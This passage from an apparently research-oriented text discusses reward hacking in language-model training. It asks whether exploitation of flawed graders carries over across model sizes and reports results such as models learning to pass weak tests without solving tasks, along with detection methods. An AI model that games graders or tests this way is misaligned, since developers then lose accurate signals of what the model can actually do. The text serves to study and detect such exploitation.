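The safest conclusion to apply to larger models is that a given flaw in a grader can cause exploitation. One controlled comparison is enough to show that this can happen, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that the effect persists from 7B to 32B. A developer that finds a 7B fork exploiting a grader has good reason to fix the grader before using it on a larger model, though it is less certain that the larger model would have found the same flaw.

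Detection methods also work on more capable models, because they test the answer regardless of which model wrote it. The renaming test worked on GPT-5 without access to its weights or reasoning. But each method catches only certain exploits, and a more capable model may find one that also passes the strict check. A positive result on such a model is therefore more reliable than a negative one.

The order of events may hold in other models. At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues asked their 14B model about a fixed set of programs. Around step 27, the model began to assess reliably whether a program solved the task. Around step 47, it could also tell whether a limited grader would accept the program, and around step 103, how a program could pass the grader without solving the task. Sustained exploitation followed at about step 164. Khalifa and colleagues report another pattern, in which cheating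 on their arithmetic puzzle began when the share of properly solved puzzles leveled off or fell.

These sequences could serve as warning signs in larger models, but they come from a few tasks with known loopholes. A model that has already learned about graders may also start partway through a sequence. In all three model families that Beigi and colleagues compared, the instruction-tuned versions ended up better at recognizing and explaining exploits than the base models.

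The step at which exploitation begins does not carry over to larger models. Deng and colleagues nearly doubled the time before exploits dominated just by changing the order of the same questions. Their simulator may help predict this step. After learning from runs of a 0.6B model, it ranked eight 4B training recipes by onset with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for rankings based on five real runs of each recipe. However, it needs training runs on the same pool of questions and a sample of answers from the larger model before that model is trained. Nobody has shown that it works across the much larger gap between Olmo and a leading company's model.

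Exploit rates don't carry over to other model sizes either, as the rise from 8% to 65% in Beigi and colleagues' models shows. The ranking of training methods can also change with size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 2B models trained with GRPO resisted an exploitable reward far better than those trained with DAPO or RLOO, but in 8B models, DAPO did about as well as GRPO.

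Finding no exploitation in one model is the least safe result to apply to another. A researcher who tested only Beigi and colleagues' 1.5B model might have judged the grader nearly harmless, but the 7B model exploited it six times as often. A low exploit rate may not even last in the same model once its grader changes. When the researchers switched a 14B model to strict tests, its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3% over 80 steps. After they restored the weak tests, the rate took 22 steps to return to 25%, compared with the 164 steps it took to reach that level the first time.
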